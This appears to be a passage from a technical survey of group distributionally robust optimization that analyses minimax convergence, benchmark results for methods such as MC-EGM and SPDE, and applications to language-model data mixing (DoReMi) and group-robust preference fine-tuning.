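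Alternating one-step updates also converge here because the term η_θη_q disappears, but they take about 277 updates to halve a deviation. A one-step method can therefore fail on an easy convex problem, even without noise, because of its update order and step sizes. Lowering η_q below b would prevent the failure in this example, but convergence would be slow when the losses are nearly linear.

In one simulation, Guo and colleagues used two sources and varied the first source's share of the data from 10% to 90%. The worst-case loss of ordinary training depended heavily on this share, while the losses of group DRO and their own method were stable. Their method had the lowest worst-case loss, as expected, because it also used the target's inputs.

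Other simulations concern the uncertainty that remains after the training problem has been solved. When the sources are very similar, small changes in the data can cause large changes in the best weights, and when one source dominates, its weight reaches the boundary of the simplex. In both cases, the estimated parameters may not follow a normal distribution even with a lot of data. Guo and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each setting and found that standard 95% confidence intervals and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Intervals from their own method, which repeatedly perturbs the estimated problem, had the correct coverage. More optimization steps would not have helped the standard intervals, because the instability comes from the data.

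### Tests of MC-EGM with exact gradients

Zhang and colleagues tested MC-EGM, their single-loop method with a moving centre and momentum, on two problems with exact gradients. They measured convergence directly, through the game-stationarity residual. One problem was

min_x max_y Σ_i (x_i⁴/4 − x_i²/2) + y·Ax,

where x and y each have 500 entries, every x_i lies between −2 and 2, and every y_i lies between −10 and 10. The fixed matrix A has singular values between 2 and 12. As in group DRO, the objective is linear in the adversary's variable.

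Plain descent-ascent cycled and never reached the target residual of 10⁻⁶. The only game-stationary pair is x = y = 0, where the objective curves downwards in every direction of x. Near this point, the updates along each pair of singular directions of A have the same form as in the two-group example with downward curvature, taking a = 1. Small deviations therefore grow at every timescale ratio, so better tuning could not have made the method settle there. Adding a moving centre stabilized the two-group example, and both smoothed descent-ascent methods reached the target here.

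The other problem is closer to group DRO. It uses 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, each with ten fixed candidate images. Ten shared weights determine how much each candidate position counts, so every position acts as a group of 20 images. The classifier is a small convolutional network with 11,978 parameters. The target residual is 10⁻².

The table lists the number of full gradient evaluations needed for both problems, and the computing time for MNIST. AGP is the alternating gradient projection method of Xu and colleagues, and Minimax-PPA is a nested method. The warm-up runs MC-EGM with a fixed centre before letting the centre move.

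| Method | Quartic problem, evaluations | MNIST, evaluations | MNIST, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent-ascent | Not reached | 9,725 | 141 |
| AGP | 380 | 7,748 | 109 |
| Smoothed GDA | 374 | 7,374 | 105 |
| Perturbed Smoothed GDA | 284 | 7,110 | 85 |
| Perturbed Smoothed FOAM | Not reached in 500 | 7,275 | 113 |
| Minimax-PPA | Not reached in 500 | 6,882 | 95 |
| MC-EGM | 217 | 6,099 | 72 |
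| MC-EGM with warm-up | 209 | 4,807 | 58 |

On MNIST, plain descent-ascent needed only 1.6 times as many evaluations as MC-EGM without the warm-up. Their worst-case rates for optimization stationarity, ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻³, differ by a factor of a million at ε = 0.01 if we ignore constants, though this comparison is rough because the test measured game stationarity. Realistic problems can evidently be much easier for plain descent-ascent than the worst case, but the method can also fail completely, as it does on the quartic problem.

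The MNIST comparison is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods. Zhang and colleagues timed one run of each method, using its best configuration from a separate parameter search. The network uses ReLU and max pooling, which are not smooth, so the theorems do not cover it. Even for smooth losses, a game residual of 0.01 would guarantee optimization stationarity only of order 0.1. The test did not measure accuracy on new images.

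### Tests of SPDE with mini-batches

SPDE and its variance-reduced form, VR-SPDE, use noisy gradients. Zhang and colleagues compared them with SGDA and several other methods on two problems. The simpler one is a toy generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to imitate real data and an adversary is trained to distinguish real data from imitations. The generator turns a random number z into φ₁ + φ₂z. The real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the correct solution is φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0.1 or −0.1.

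A penalty of 0.001 times the squared length of the adversary's variable makes this problem strongly concave. SGDA used step sizes of 0.05 for the generator and 0.10 for the adversary, a tenth of the values Yang and colleagues had used, because the larger steps immediately pushed variables to the limits of their allowed range. By the end of the runs, VR-SPDE had done best, and both it and SPDE were closer to the correct solution and had smaller game residuals than the other methods.

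The other test is a genuine group DRO problem on w8a, a standard classification dataset, with one group for each of the two labels. Training minimizes the larger of the two groups' average logistic losses plus a small non-convex penalty on the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues gave each method eight candidate settings and compared the methods using the same five random seeds and the same number of gradient evaluations.

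The best setting for SGDA was η_θ = 7⁻³ and η_q = 7⁻¹, or about 0.003 and 0.143, a timescale ratio of 49. Both values are powers of 7, which suggests that one number determined both step sizes. If so, the search did not vary the ratio independently, and another combination might have worked better. The nested method SAPD+ used a step size of 0.15 for the model, ten times its step size of 0.015 for the weights, so a timescale ratio that works for one algorithm may not work for another.

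SPDE used a step size of 0.15 for both variables and a penalty of strength 0.05 on the weights. With two groups, this penalty varies by at most 0.0125, while the logistic loss is initially about 0.69 if the parameters start at zero. VR-SPDE refreshed its gradient estimate with a batch of 32 after every 20 gradient requests and used batches of 2 in between. Both methods made more progress than the others for the same number of evaluations. This supports their practical use on this problem, although the convergence theorem does not cover these settings.

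### Language models

*DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) uses group DRO to choose the training data for a language model. It first trains a small reference model, then trains another small model with group DRO, treating each source of text, such as Wikipedia or books, as a group. A group's loss is the amount by which the new model's loss exceeds the reference model's, with negative differences set to zero. Comparing against the reference model keeps the adversary from giving more weight to text that is simply hard to predict.

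After each multiplicative update with η_q = 1, DoReMi mixes the weights with uniform weights, giving the uniform weights a share of 0.001. It averages the resulting weights over the run and uses the averages as the data proportions for a larger model. On the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the proportions for a model with 8 billion. These proportions raised average accuracy on a set of downstream tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default proportions, and the larger model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of the model trained with the default proportions.

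A step size of 1 makes the weights change quickly. If one source's excess loss is 0.1 above another's, its relative weight grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every ten steps. The mixing keeps every weight above 0.001/22, so the adversary can restore a neglected source's weight within about 100 steps at the same loss difference. The large step size also amplifies noise. Errors in the loss difference with a standard deviation of 0.05 can change the logarithm of the weight ratio by about 1 in 400 steps.

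Averaging should reduce the effect of these swings on the final proportions. For convex losses, a guarantee holds for the average weights and the average model together. DoReMi keeps only the weights and trains a different, non-convex model with them, so the accuracy gain does not show that the original game converged.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies the approach to fine-tuning language models. The data are pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred, and the groups are populations with different preferences. Multiplicative updates give more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly. In tests on survey data from several countries, this improved the results for the worst-off groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. The convergence analysis covers log-linear models, for which the preference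 loss is convex, but not the language models used in the experiments.

### Step sizes in practice and in the proofs

The experiments that report both step sizes use far smaller timescale ratios than those in the non-convex theorems. The last column below assumes ε = 0.1 and sets the smoothness constant, gradient bound and noise level to 1 where the theorem needs them. For Adult, it also assumes that no weight falls below exp(−10). The value for the toy network uses κ = 500, the network's approximate condition number near the solution.

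| Experiment | Model step | Adversary's step | Ratio used | Ratio in the closest theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on Adult | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 410 million |
| SGDA on the toy generative network | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 4 million |
| SGDA on w8a | 0.003 | 0.143 | 49 | 164 million |

The real constants for these problems could be quite different, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The theorems give ratios that suffice for every problem in a class, so a much smaller ratio can still work on a particular problem. But the experiments do not show which ratios are safe, because none of them varies only η_q.

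Test accuracy is also a poor measure of convergence for neural networks. In the two-group game with losses θ and −θ, the step sizes from the Adult experiment would produce cycles of about 63 iterations, so a run of 200 would stop partway through its fourth cycle. Real networks may not cycle this way, but if they did, a single test accuracy at the end of training would not show it. The worst-group training loss and the group weights over time would be more informative.

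The choice of the final model can hide the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues used the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy in their tuned comparison, whereas the theorems apply to an average model or a random one from the run. Validation can find a good model in a run that never converges. This is useful in practice, but the chosen model's accuracy is little evidence of whether further training would preserve that accuracy.
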